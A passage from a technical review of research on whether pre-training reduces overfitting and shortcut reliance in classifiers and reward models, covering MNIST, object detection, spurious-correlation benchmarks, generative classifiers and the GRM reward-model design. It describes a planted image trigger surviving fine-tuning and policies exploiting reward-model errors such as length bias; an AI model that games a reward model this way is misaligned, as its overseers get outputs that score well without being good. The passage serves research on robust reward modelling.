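One earlier result still favoured the optimisation account. Bengio and colleagues limited the top layer to 20 units, so that it could not memorise the training data, and found that pre-training reduced both training and test error. But they stopped training early, which is a form of regularisation and could have kept the randomly initialised networks from fitting the training data fully. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without early stopping, the pre-trained networks had higher training error and lower test error, as expected of a regulariser.

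This is good evidence that pre-training can reduce overfitting in the narrow sense. The networks, labels and loss were the same, the experiments used many seeds, and the comparison at equal training loss removes the most obvious alternative explanation. The evidence has no direct bearing on shortcuts, because the test digits came from the same source as the training digits.

### Depth, width and the learned functions

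The benefit of pre-training grew with depth. Without pre-training, test error rose beyond two hidden layers and varied much more from seed to seed, and networks with five hidden layers failed to train. With pre-training, error fell steadily up to four hidden layers and rose at five.

Erhan and colleagues also varied the width of the layers from 25 to 800 units and found that pre-training helped large networks but harmed small ones. They suggest that a small layer has room only for the features that account for most of the variation among images, which may not be the features that distinguish one digit from another. If reward models behave similarly, experiments on very small ones could understate the benefit of pre-training for large ones, or even wrongly suggest that it is harmful.

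Ordinary regularisers that penalise the size of the weights gave a small gain on MNIST, far less than pre-training did. Erhan and colleagues also tried pre-training only the bottom one or two layers of a three-layer network. The more layers they pre-trained, the better the network did on test data and the higher its final training loss, again as one would expect of a regulariser.

They then compared the functions learned by 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without. Throughout training, they repeatedly joined each network's outputs on the test set into one long list and mapped these lists onto a plane. The two groups began in different regions and stayed there. The pre-trained networks occupied a much smaller region and grew more alike during fine-tuning, while the others grew further apart. Each pre-trained network had its own random seed, so separate pre-training runs on the same images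 led to similar functions. This supports the worry that reward models from different pre-training runs will share errors if the runs used much the same text, though more accurate networks will also agree more simply because they are right more often.

### When labels never run out

An ordinary regulariser becomes less useful as labelled data grow, but early evidence suggested that pre-training might not. The lecture slide *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data* describes an experiment by Ranzato and colleagues with 600,000 additional distorted digits, in which layer-by-layer pre-training reduced error from 0.49% to 0.39%. On a test set of 10,000 digits, this is a difference of ten images, which could easily be chance.

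Erhan and colleagues also ran experiments on InfiniteMNIST, which produces a practically endless supply of labelled digits by randomly deforming the MNIST originals. The pre-trained networks learned from 2.5 million examples without labels and then 7.5 million with labels, while the comparison networks learned from 10 million with labels. Although the pre-trained networks saw a quarter fewer labels, they made fewer errors on incoming examples, and their advantage did not shrink as training continued. Their features also persisted through the labelled training, with the first layer looking almost unchanged and the third changing most.

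It is hard to call this regularisation. Almost every example is new to the network, so training error and error on new examples converge, and there is little overfitting to prevent. As theory predicts, the best strength for a weight penalty here was zero. When Erhan and colleagues went back over the 10 million training examples, a pre-trained network with one hidden layer made fewer errors on them throughout than one without pre-training, as the optimisation account predicts. In a shorter conference version of the paper, they still describe the role of pre-training as mainly regularisation, but say that these results call for a "more nuanced interpretation".

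They reconcile the two findings through the strong influence of early examples on the choice of basin, which would let a randomly initialised network overfit its first examples, however many follow. To test for this influence, they divided the 10 million examples into ten blocks, replaced one block at a time with new examples, and measured how much the trained network's outputs changed. The earliest blocks had more influence than those in the middle, and pre-trained networks were less sensitive to them. (The last examples also had a large influence, because the learning rate stayed constant.)

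The experiment has two weaknesses. Erhan and colleagues used only one random seed on InfiniteMNIST, but hundreds on MNIST. The images were also less varied than their number suggests, because each was a deformed copy of an MNIST digit. Error on incoming examples therefore measures how well a network handles new deformations, but is weak evidence of how well it handles new handwriting.

A simpler explanation for the benefit of pre-training is that the networks of the time were hard to train. Without pre-training, networks with three hidden layers did worse than networks with one on InfiniteMNIST, and overfitting is an unlikely reason because the examples never run out. If training difficulty was the reason, part of the benefit would disappear once researchers found other ways to train deep networks.

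### Why image classifiers stopped using it

Those other ways arrived within a few years. The networks in Erhan and colleagues' experiments used the logistic function σ in every hidden layer, and its slope is never more than 1/4. Gradient descent multiplies these slopes together as it works back from the output, so four layers shrink the signal to the lowest weights by a factor of at least 256, ignoring the effect of the weights themselves. A rectified linear unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 when x is positive, so it does not shrink the signal in this way.

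Dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each training step, gave researchers another way to reduce overfitting, and ImageNet provided more than a million labelled photographs. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with rectified linear units and dropout on ImageNet, starting from random weights, and it far outperformed its competitors. Researchers soon stopped using layer-by-layer pre-training for image classifiers when they had plenty of labels.

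Better scaling of the starting weights also helped, which makes the earlier test of that explanation look narrow. Erhan and colleagues had tried only one alternative distribution of weights, and they noted that its many extreme values might have hurt performance. Their test shows that the sizes of pre-trained weights don't explain the benefit, but not whether some other random start would have done as well.

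### Training from scratch with enough labels

Researchers continued to pre-train image networks, but on ImageNet's labels. This is supervised pre-training, so it can't show what learning to generate images contributes, but it does test how long the influence of a good starting point lasts. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared ImageNet pre-training with random starting weights for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. They used COCO, a set of 118,000 labelled training images. Their only changes to the standard system were to train for longer and to normalise activations in a way that works without pre-training.

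On the usual schedule of 180,000 training steps, the pre-trained network was clearly ahead, with an average precision (a combined score for finding and naming objects, out of 100) of 40.3 against 36.8. After 540,000 steps the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. He and colleagues then reduced the number of labelled images, choosing the training settings to suit the pre-trained network each time:

| Labelled images | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Random start |
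|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Pre-training made no difference to final accuracy with 10,000 or more images, but it made a large difference with fewer. With 1,000 images, the randomly initialised network eventually reached the same training loss as the pre-trained one but did far worse on new images. Erhan and colleagues had found the same pattern on MNIST. Searching for better settings raised the randomly initialised network's score only to 5.4. The pre-trained network also overfitted when it was trained on 35,000 images with the settings meant for the full dataset.

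*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) reports a similar result at a much larger scale. A network trained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million labelled images, did better when it started from ImageNet pre-trained weights for the first 15 million training steps, after which a network started from random weights caught up. *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021) cites later work that also found ImageNet pre-training less valuable as detection data increase. These findings are evidence against the idea that a good initialization keeps its advantage however many labels follow, at least for modern image networks.

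Preference datasets are probably small enough for pre-training to still matter. COCO images contain about seven labelled objects each, and naming one of 80 categories takes at most 6.3 bits. A model trained from random weights stops matching a pre-trained one when the dataset shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images, which is therefore roughly 55 to 19 kilobytes of category labels, not counting the bounding boxes. Forty thousand preference comparisons supply at most 5 kilobytes. The comparison is crude because the tasks are so different, but a reward model that starts from random weights also has to learn language.

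Results on a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, suggest that the benefit of pre-training depends on more than the number of images. With 15,000 training images, the pre-trained network scored 82.7, while the randomly initialised one scored 77.6 even after much longer training. These images average only 2.3 objects each, or about 35,000 in all, whereas 10,000 COCO images contain about 70,000. He and colleagues suspect that having fewer objects and categories has much the same effect as having fewer images.

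### Searching for the classifier's errors

All of these studies measured error on images that weren't chosen for their effect on the network. None optimised images against the classifier's output, as a policy optimises text against a reward model. The pre-trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers still made about 137 mistakes on the test set, and we can't tell from a lower error rate whether the remaining mistakes are harder to find by optimisation.

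The closest thing to such a search is a method Erhan and colleagues used to see what the networks had learned. They used gradient ascent to adjust the pixels of a random image until it activated a chosen hidden unit as strongly as possible. For top-layer units in a pre-trained network, the resulting images resembled whole digits. Without pre-training, the images for the second and third layers were harder to interpret. If a reward model's score behaved like those top-layer units, increasing it would tend to produce recognisably good answers rather than nonsense. But Erhan and colleagues judged the images by eye, and they optimised hidden units rather than the network's final output.

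## Experiments on pre-training and misleading cues in classifiers

Later researchers did search for a classifier's errors, and one kind of pre-training made those errors harder to find. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) wrote *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* in response to He and colleagues, whose object detectors had ended up equally accurate with and without pre-training. They tested image classifiers on adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 levels.

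On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary network correctly classified 96.0% of unaltered images and none of the images altered to mislead it. Adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images, raised accuracy on such images to 45.8%. Networks that were first adversarially trained on ImageNet reached 57.4%. Accuracy on unaltered images was about the same with this pre-training (87.1%) as without it (87.3%), so an ordinary held-out test would have shown no benefit. But the gain depended on using altered images in pre-training, since pre-training on unaltered images gave no substantial robustness. Language models are normally pre-trained on ordinary text, without such attacks.

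Hendrycks and colleagues also replaced some training labels with wrong ones, at eleven levels of corruption, and averaged the test error across the levels. Pre-training reduced this average from 28.7% to 15.9%. The average was 14.5% when they removed the ImageNet categories related to CIFAR-10, so the improvement didn't depend on having already learned those categories. This matters for reward models because many preference labels are wrong. However, the pre-trained networks trained for 10 passes over the data and the others for 100, and networks memorise wrong labels late in training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stopping early, which pre-training makes practical.

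The wrong labels were random, so no cue predicted them. The experiment therefore tests overfitting but not reliance on shortcuts. The pre-training also used ImageNet's labels, so it wasn't generative.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

Text classifiers are closer to reward models because their pre-training is usually generative, as it is for BERT and RoBERTa. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared such networks with older kinds of text model on data from new sources. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, an older network's performance fell by over 35% on text from a new source, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. The older models had different architectures, so the difference could come from architecture or pre-training. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because some of the older models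 used word representations learned from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT learned from about 3 billion.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) added the missing comparison, a BERT network that started from random weights. It used two tasks with known shortcuts. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, which is usually true when the two share most of their words. HANS is a test set where this rule fails. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" doesn't follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists", although the longer sentence contains every word of the shorter one. In QQP, the classifier decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In PAWS, the matching test set, swapping two words changes the meaning.

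| Network | Pre-training text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random start | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-Base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pre-training helped a good deal on HANS but made no clear difference on PAWS. Networks pre-trained on ten times as much text did better still on HANS. The randomly initialized network was also much worse on ordinary MNLI questions, so it may have failed on HANS partly because it hadn't learned the task at all.

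To find the source of the gain on HANS, Tu and colleagues looked for counterexamples in the training data. MNLI has 393,000 examples, and in just 727 of them the second sentence reuses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The researchers removed examples where the second sentence didn't follow, starting with those that shared the most words. After they had removed 6.4%, most pre-trained networks were close to guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not have this effect. So pre-training had made the networks better at learning from a few counterexamples that shared words are a poor guide, but had not taught them this by itself.

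The number of counterexamples a network needs depends on how hard the right rule is to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on examples like those in HANS, every network soon reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, the networks reached only about 90%, even with all 11,990 training examples. Length in preference data may be more like PAWS, since judging whether a long answer is good is presumably harder than noticing that it is long. The shorter answer is preferred in roughly 40% of WebGPT pairs, so counterexamples are plentiful, yet the reward model of Singhal and colleagues still depended on length.

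Counterexamples also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions levelled off after about three passes over the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The InstructGPT team stopped after one pass. If preference data behave like MNLI, stopping that early limits overfitting but may leave the reward model relying on shortcuts.

### Extrapolation and dataset bias

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a classifier fails on new data. One is failure to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs is used at night. The other is dataset bias, a misleading pattern in the training data. If 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, the classifier may get an outdoor cat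 wrong even though it was trained on some. The paper's rule of thumb is that pre-training can help with extrapolation but not with dataset bias.

They derive the rule from logistic regression. Suppose that the training inputs vary in only some directions, and that the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from starting weights w_init then ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init at right angles to the training inputs),

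where w* depends only on the training data. The starting weights affect the result only in directions that the data don't cover.

In the earlier example, the data fix only the sum of the weights on quality and length, which is 2, so the starting point determines how that total is split. Gradient descent ends at weights of 1.5 on quality and 0.5 on length if it starts from 1 and 0, and at 0.5 and 1.5 if it starts from 0 and 1. Once the data include pairs in which the better answer is shorter, the data determine both weights, so every starting point leads to the same result and pre-training would make no difference. However, the theorem assumes fixed features and training that continues until the loss reaches its minimum. A reward model that trains for a single pass on changing features meets neither condition.

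To compare networks of different accuracy fairly, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained many networks from random weights and plotted their accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data. The points fell close to a line, and the researchers measured how far each pre-trained network was above it. This method deals with the difficulty in Tu and colleagues' comparison, where the pre-trained networks were better at everything.

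In one test, half of the training images had a colour tint that matched their category, but the tints in the test images were random. Pre-trained networks were barely above the line. They were well above it when the test images were upside down or had tints that never appeared in training. The same pattern appeared in existing datasets. Some of 55 pre-trained networks did much better than expected on sketches of ImageNet objects, but on new photographs that closely resembled ImageNet, the best of them gained only 1.8 percentage points.

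The one exception was that pre-training helped somewhat when 90% of the training images carried the matching tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that images with other tints had become so rare that handling them was close to extrapolation, and they explain Tu and colleagues' results on HANS in the same way. The two studies therefore agree more than they first appear to. Pre-training helps when counterexamples are rare, makes little difference when they are common, and can't replace them when they are absent.

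If the training data are the problem, a small amount of better data may help more than further pre-training. CelebA is a large set of photographs of celebrities, in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A classifier that learns to recognise blond hair from these photographs tends to miss blond men, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the subgroup it classifies worst) is low. A pre-trained network fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA was barely more robust than networks trained from random weights, but it was accurate and robust when fine-tuned on just 64 images. Half of these were photographs of women, and the other half were copies with the hair colour changed, so only hair colour could predict the label. Networks trained from random weights needed far more images of this kind to become as accurate.

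Preference data could include similar pairs, in which two answers differ only in quality. Stiennon and colleagues edited summaries to make somewhat similar pairs, but used them for testing. By the same reasoning, pre-training should protect a reward model more against a policy that drifts into strange text than against one that writes the long answers the reward model has learned to favour. This extension to reward models is uncertain, partly because one network in these experiments had learned to match images with captions and the other to predict labels, and neither had learned to generate images.

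### Biases that come from pre-training

If fine-tuning leaves some of the starting weights unchanged, it also leaves any errors in them. Salman, Jain and colleagues (*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, 2022) planted such an error by adding a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and pre-training a network on the result. They then fine-tuned the network on other tasks whose training images contained no squares. Adding the square to a test image still often changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

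The effect was strongest when they froze the pre-trained layers and trained only the last one, and weaker but still present when they fine-tuned every layer. They then added the square at random to images of every category in the fine-tuning data, so that it no longer predicted the category. This removed the error when they fine-tuned every layer, but not when they froze the pre-trained layers.

This complicates a prediction from theory that reward models should be harder to exploit when developers protect the pre-trained features, because freezing preserves harmful features as well as useful ones. Whether freezing helps or hurts overall will depend on whether the worst shortcuts come from the preference labels or from the base model.

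Salman and colleagues found errors of this kind that they had not planted. They pasted the round yellow shape of a tennis ball, which is a category in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, onto CIFAR-10 test images. This changed the predictions of networks that had started from ImageNet weights, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not particularly sensitive to it. Pre-training therefore gave an attacker a way to exploit the classifier that a random start would not have. The pre-training was again supervised, but the reward models that inherited different values from Llama and Gemma suggest that generative pre-training can pass on biases too.

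### How a shortcut crowds out other features

The studies so far test whether a different starting point protects a classifier against shortcuts. Another possible approach is to change what the classifier learns to do, which requires explaining why ordinary training tends to make classifiers rely on shortcuts.

Classifiers come to rely on misleading cues partly because they can learn them faster. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses a simple linear network by splitting its output into components that learn at different rates. The remaining error in a component shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and λ is larger for features that many examples share. Suppose λ is ten times larger for the background of a photograph than for the animal in it. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the background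 component, it has removed only 37% of the error in the animal component.

Longer training need not restore the balance. Lim and colleagues group the examples into clusters, and show that if the clusters' centres lie at right angles, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has size

π_k m_k / (s + π_k m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and s is the average variance within clusters. Take two large clusters with 45% of the examples each, in which the shortcut works, and two small ones with 5% each, in which it fails. Let every m_k be 1. If s is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 for the large clusters and 0.09 for the small ones. If s is only 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.98. The shortcut thus keeps its advantage when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as real ones do.

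That analysis uses squared error. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that with the loss classifiers normally use, a shortcut also removes the signal that would teach the network anything else. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's score has size 1 − p. At the start, p is about 0.5 and so is the gradient. Once the background alone brings p to 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, and a typical photograph has one-fiftieth of its former influence on the weights. The few photographs with misleading backgrounds still have large gradients, but a big network can memorise them.

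The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, so this can happen in reward models. It should matter most for shortcuts that are nearly always right. On WebGPT, preferring the longer answer is right only slightly more than half the time, so most of the gradient would remain after a model learned this shortcut.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

Li and colleagues address this with a generative classifier, which learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given the label, and chooses the label for which p(x|y)p(y) is largest. An ordinary, discriminative classifier learns p(y|x) instead. Because a generative classifier has to model the whole input, it can't stop learning once it has found a shortcut.

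For text, they put a marker for the label before the first word and train a language model to predict the words that follow. To classify a new comment, they run the model once with each label and add up the log-probabilities of the words. If the total is −210 with the marker for "toxic" and −213 with the marker for "not toxic", and both labels are equally common, the probability that the comment is toxic is σ(3), or about 0.95. The classification depends on a difference of 3 out of more than 200, so nearly everything the model learns about the text is irrelevant to the label.

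For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. They add noise to an image, have the model predict that noise under each label, and choose the label with the smallest error. They repeat this with 100 noise samples per label on most benchmarks, and they concede that this takes an impractical amount of computation.

They tested the method on five standard benchmarks, training all the classifiers from random weights. Waterbirds asks for the type of bird when 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. CelebA asks for hair colour. Camelyon uses tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and FMoW uses satellite images from later years. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, with groups defined by the people it mentions. The harder test is accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon and worst-group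 accuracy for the others:

| Benchmark | Ordinary test: discriminative | Ordinary test: generative | Harder test: discriminative | Harder test: best method designed against shortcuts | Harder test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
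| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on every harder test, but its lead varied widely. On CelebA it was only half a point ahead of a discriminative network trained on equal numbers from each class. On Waterbirds and FMoW it also did better on ordinary test data, and its results lay on the same trend line as those of the discriminative classifiers. Its gain on these two datasets may therefore reflect less overfitting in general, without any special resistance to shortcuts. On CelebA and CivilComments it did better on the worst group than discriminative classifiers with the same accuracy on ordinary test data, which is stronger evidence of such resistance.

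The Waterbirds figure also depends partly on pre-training. The diffusion models worked on images compressed by a network that had already learned to reconstruct pictures from other datasets. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple linear compression fitted to each benchmark, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above 32.2%. On CelebA and Camelyon the linear version did slightly better, so they conclude that pre-training doesn't explain their results. The drop on Waterbirds could be a small sign that generative pre-training helps against shortcuts, but the linear method is also cruder, which may account for the drop instead.

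To test their explanation, they measured the size of the gradient from individual CivilComments examples during training, comparing majority examples with a minority group, toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative classifier, the majority gradient soon fell almost to zero, while the minority gradient started high and then declined. In the generative classifier, the two gradients stayed similar and rose slightly. These results fit their explanation of a lost training signal. But a large gradient shows only that the network is still learning something about the text, and most of what it learns may be unrelated to toxicity.

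Generative classifiers can also do well because they need fewer labels, an advantage that Ng and Jordan found in linear models and that has nothing to do with shortcuts. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, looked for this advantage in 2,835 training runs on nine text datasets, again from random weights. With twelve-layer networks, generative classifiers did better when labels were few. With one-layer networks, they never had an advantage, and the discriminative classifier pulled ahead as labels increased.

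### When the generative method loses

Li and colleagues also compared the two approaches on artificial data, where they could control how reliable each feature was. The label y is +1 or −1. A core feature equals y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.15. A shortcut feature has the same sign as y 90% of the time. Another 1,024 features are pure noise. The discriminative method is logistic regression, and the generative method is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian distribution with the same spread to each class.

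Linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but only linear discriminant analysis was as accurate when the shortcut misled as when it helped. It put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. With so many noise features, logistic regression can fit a small training set by memorising noise, and it relied on the shortcut for most of its accuracy on new data.

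The generative method does well here because it gives more weight to features that vary less within a class. For features that vary independently within each class, linear discriminant analysis weights each one by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class. The core feature's averages are +1 and −1 and its variance is 0.0225, so its weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89. If the shortcut has size 1, its averages are +0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4.

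That preference becomes a weakness when the core feature is noisy. When Li and colleagues raised its standard deviation to 0.6, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression overall and on the misleading examples. In the calculation, the weight on the core feature falls from 89 to 5.6, not far above the shortcut's 4.4. Linear discriminant analysis then classifies a misleading example correctly only if the core feature exceeds 0.8 in the correct direction, which happens 63% of the time. Logistic regression with unlimited data would give the shortcut a weight of log 9, or 2.2, and classify 84% of misleading examples correctly. Linear discriminant analysis gives the shortcut twice that weight because it treats a two-valued feature as if it followed a bell curve.

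Which classifier did better also depended on the strength of the noise features. When they were weak, logistic regression had little to memorise and was more accurate both overall and on the misleading examples. When they were strong, linear discriminant analysis was more accurate on both. In between, logistic regression was more accurate overall and linear discriminant analysis was more accurate on the misleading examples, the same pattern as in CelebA and CivilComments.

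Preference data may resemble the less favourable case. Labellers often disagree, so even a perfect measure of quality would predict their choices imperfectly. A generative method would then be less likely to rely on quality rather than a cue such as length.

### Adding text prediction without the label

Generative classifiers and networks in generative pre-training both learn to predict their inputs. If predicting text produces better features, and better features protect against shortcuts, then both should resist shortcuts for the same reason. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on CivilComments by moving the label marker from the beginning of each comment to the end.

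With the marker at the end, the network first predicts the words of the comment and then predicts the label from them, so it learns p(x) and p(y|x). With the marker at the beginning, it learns p(x|y). A third version learns only p(y|x). All three have the same architecture and number of parameters.

| What the network learned | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
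| The text, and the label given the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the text made no difference to worst-group accuracy unless the network was given the label while predicting. Li and colleagues therefore reject the idea that text prediction helps by teaching better features in general.

The result is striking because both generative versions model the same joint probability of a comment x and its label y, which can be written as p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y). Networks that learned either version perfectly would classify every comment identically, so the difference must come from what imperfect networks learn during training. When the label is at the end, only one of up to 512 predictions concerns the label, and the gradient from that prediction fades once a shortcut fits. The other predictions still produce a gradient, but it doesn't connect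 the words to the label. When the label is at the beginning, it can help predict every word, so the network keeps learning how toxic comments differ from harmless ones.

An ordinary reward model is closer to the version with the label at the end, since it first learns to model text and then learns to score it. On this evidence, pre-training on text prediction should not be enough to keep it from relying on a shortcut.

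The advantage of modelling the text given the label depends on the baseline. It shrinks from 26 points to 8 against the discriminative networks in the main comparison, which had a different architecture and reached 53.3% on the worst group, and to 3 against the best method designed against shortcuts, which reached 58.1%. Modelling the text given the label also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 11 points. Some of this could be due to a change of threshold. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, as the minority group in the gradient measurement did, a classifier can do better on it by calling more comments toxic, but it would then mislabel more harmless ones.

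None of this affects the comparison between 35.7% and 35.4%, the one relevant to pre-training. But that comparison leaves out most of what generative pre-training provides. The network was trained to predict only the comments already in the training set. A base model has been trained on the same words in a vast range of other contexts, and may have learned distinctions that the comments alone could not teach. The largest generative classifier in Li and colleagues' text experiments also had only 42 million parameters.

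The order of training also differed. Li and colleagues' network started from random weights and learned to predict text and labels together, so the shortcut could influence its features from the beginning. In pre-training, the network learns features before it is trained on any labels. Erhan and colleagues' explanation depends on this order, because it attributes the benefit to the weights from which training on the labels starts.

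Tu and colleagues' results suggest that pre-training on outside text does matter. BERT-Base scored 12.6 points higher on HANS with pre-training than without, and RoBERTa-Base, which has the same architecture but was pre-trained on ten times as much text, scored another 11.6 points higher. These networks learned p(y|x) during fine-tuning, as reward models do. Their advantage came from making better use of rare counterexamples, and most of it disappeared when the counterexamples were removed. This is a different benefit from the one Li and colleagues tested for.

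Li and colleagues compared the generative classifier with a pre-trained discriminative network only once, on CelebA. Starting from ImageNet weights improved the discriminative network's results but did not significantly close the gap. The network had learned those weights from 1.2 million labelled photographs, so the comparison does not show what effect pre-training it to generate images would have had.

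## Reward models that keep a text-generation objective

The networks in Li and colleagues' text experiments started from random weights, so they had no pre-trained features to lose. A reward model does have such features, and in theory it should be harder to exploit if training on preference data doesn't overwrite them. Freezing the features preserves them but prevents the model from adapting them to its task. Developers can instead keep training the model to predict text while it learns to score.

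### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared ways of training an image classifier from a pre-trained network. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a new output layer, while full fine-tuning trains both at once. They measured accuracy on data from the same source as the training images and on ten test sets from other sources, such as photographs for a classifier trained on sketches:

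| What was trained | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The problem starts with the output layer's random initial weights. Fine-tuning adjusts this layer and the features together until they fit the training examples. This changes the features of inputs that resemble those examples more than the features of very different inputs. The output layer ends up matched to the changed features, so it scores the very different inputs inaccurately.

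A hypothetical numerical example illustrates this. A reward model scores answers that can contain prose of quality p and code of quality c, and people want the score to be p + c. Pre-training has given the model a single feature, b_p × p + b_c × c, with b_p and b_c both equal to 1, so the feature equals the score people want. The model's score is v times this feature, and v starts at 0. The training answers contain only prose.

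If training changes only v, then v rises to 1, and the model scores code correctly without having seen any. If gradient descent on squared error changes everything in very small steps, b_p rises along with v, and b_p² − v² stays equal to 1. Training ends when v × b_p = 1, at b_p = 1.27 and v = 0.79. Since b_c hasn't changed, a unit of code quality now adds only 0.79 to the score. The model scores prose perfectly, so a held-out test on prose wouldn't reveal the error. If v had started at 1, training would have had nothing to correct, which is why training the output layer first helps.

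Kumar and colleagues prove their result for infinitesimally small steps, so large early updates aren't the cause. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In the example, it would leave v even further below 1. In the experiments, fine-tuning averaged only 61.3% on the other sources even when the researchers used those same test sets to choose its stopping point and learning rate. Linear probing averaged 67.1%.

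On a set of animal pictures, fine-tuning shifted the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Training the output layer before fine-tuning reduced both shifts to about 0.001.

Linear probing beats full fine-tuning only when the features are good and the new data are very different from the training data. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set built to closely imitate the training data, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. The networks had been pre-trained to match images with captions or to recognise altered copies of the same image, neither of which is a generative task. Like Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb, the theory concerns extrapolation, not misleading patterns in the training data.

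### Adding a text-prediction loss

A reward model usually has the same combination of good features and a random output layer. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, cite the distortion result as the reason for their design, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). It keeps the base model's original output layer, which predicts words, and adds a reward head beside it. Both layers read the same internal features, and training minimises

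loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss.

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The text loss that worked best raises the probability of the preferred answer:

text loss = −log σ(β log π(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the word-predicting layer gives to the preferred answer y after the prompt x. By default, α is 0.01 and β is 0.1.

The text loss has a small weight. If a preferred answer has a log-probability of −100, then β log π is −10 and the text loss is about 10, which adds 0.1 to the total after weighting. The preference loss adds 0.69 when the two scores are equal. For long answers, the text loss is almost exactly β times the ordinary next-word prediction loss. Yang and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss with α = 0.001, which gives it about the same weight, and got similar results.

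They derive the text loss from a contest between the reward model r and a policy that tries to exploit it. The reward model should minimise

preference loss + γ × max over π of [average reward of π − β × KL(π, π_ref)],

where π_ref is the policy's starting point and γ sets how much the contest matters. The best policy for the adversary has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

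where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this policy back into the brackets gives an average of β log Z(x). Rearranging the formula for π* shows that, for any answer y,

β log Z(x) = r(x,y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preference loss, so the researchers can assume that preferred answers have an average score of zero. Averaging over preferred answers then removes r(x,y). In the remaining expression, the adversary gains least when π* gives preferred answers a high probability, and the text loss raises that probability. Intuitively, an adversary that has found overscored outputs puts most of its probability on them and has little left for the answers people preferred.

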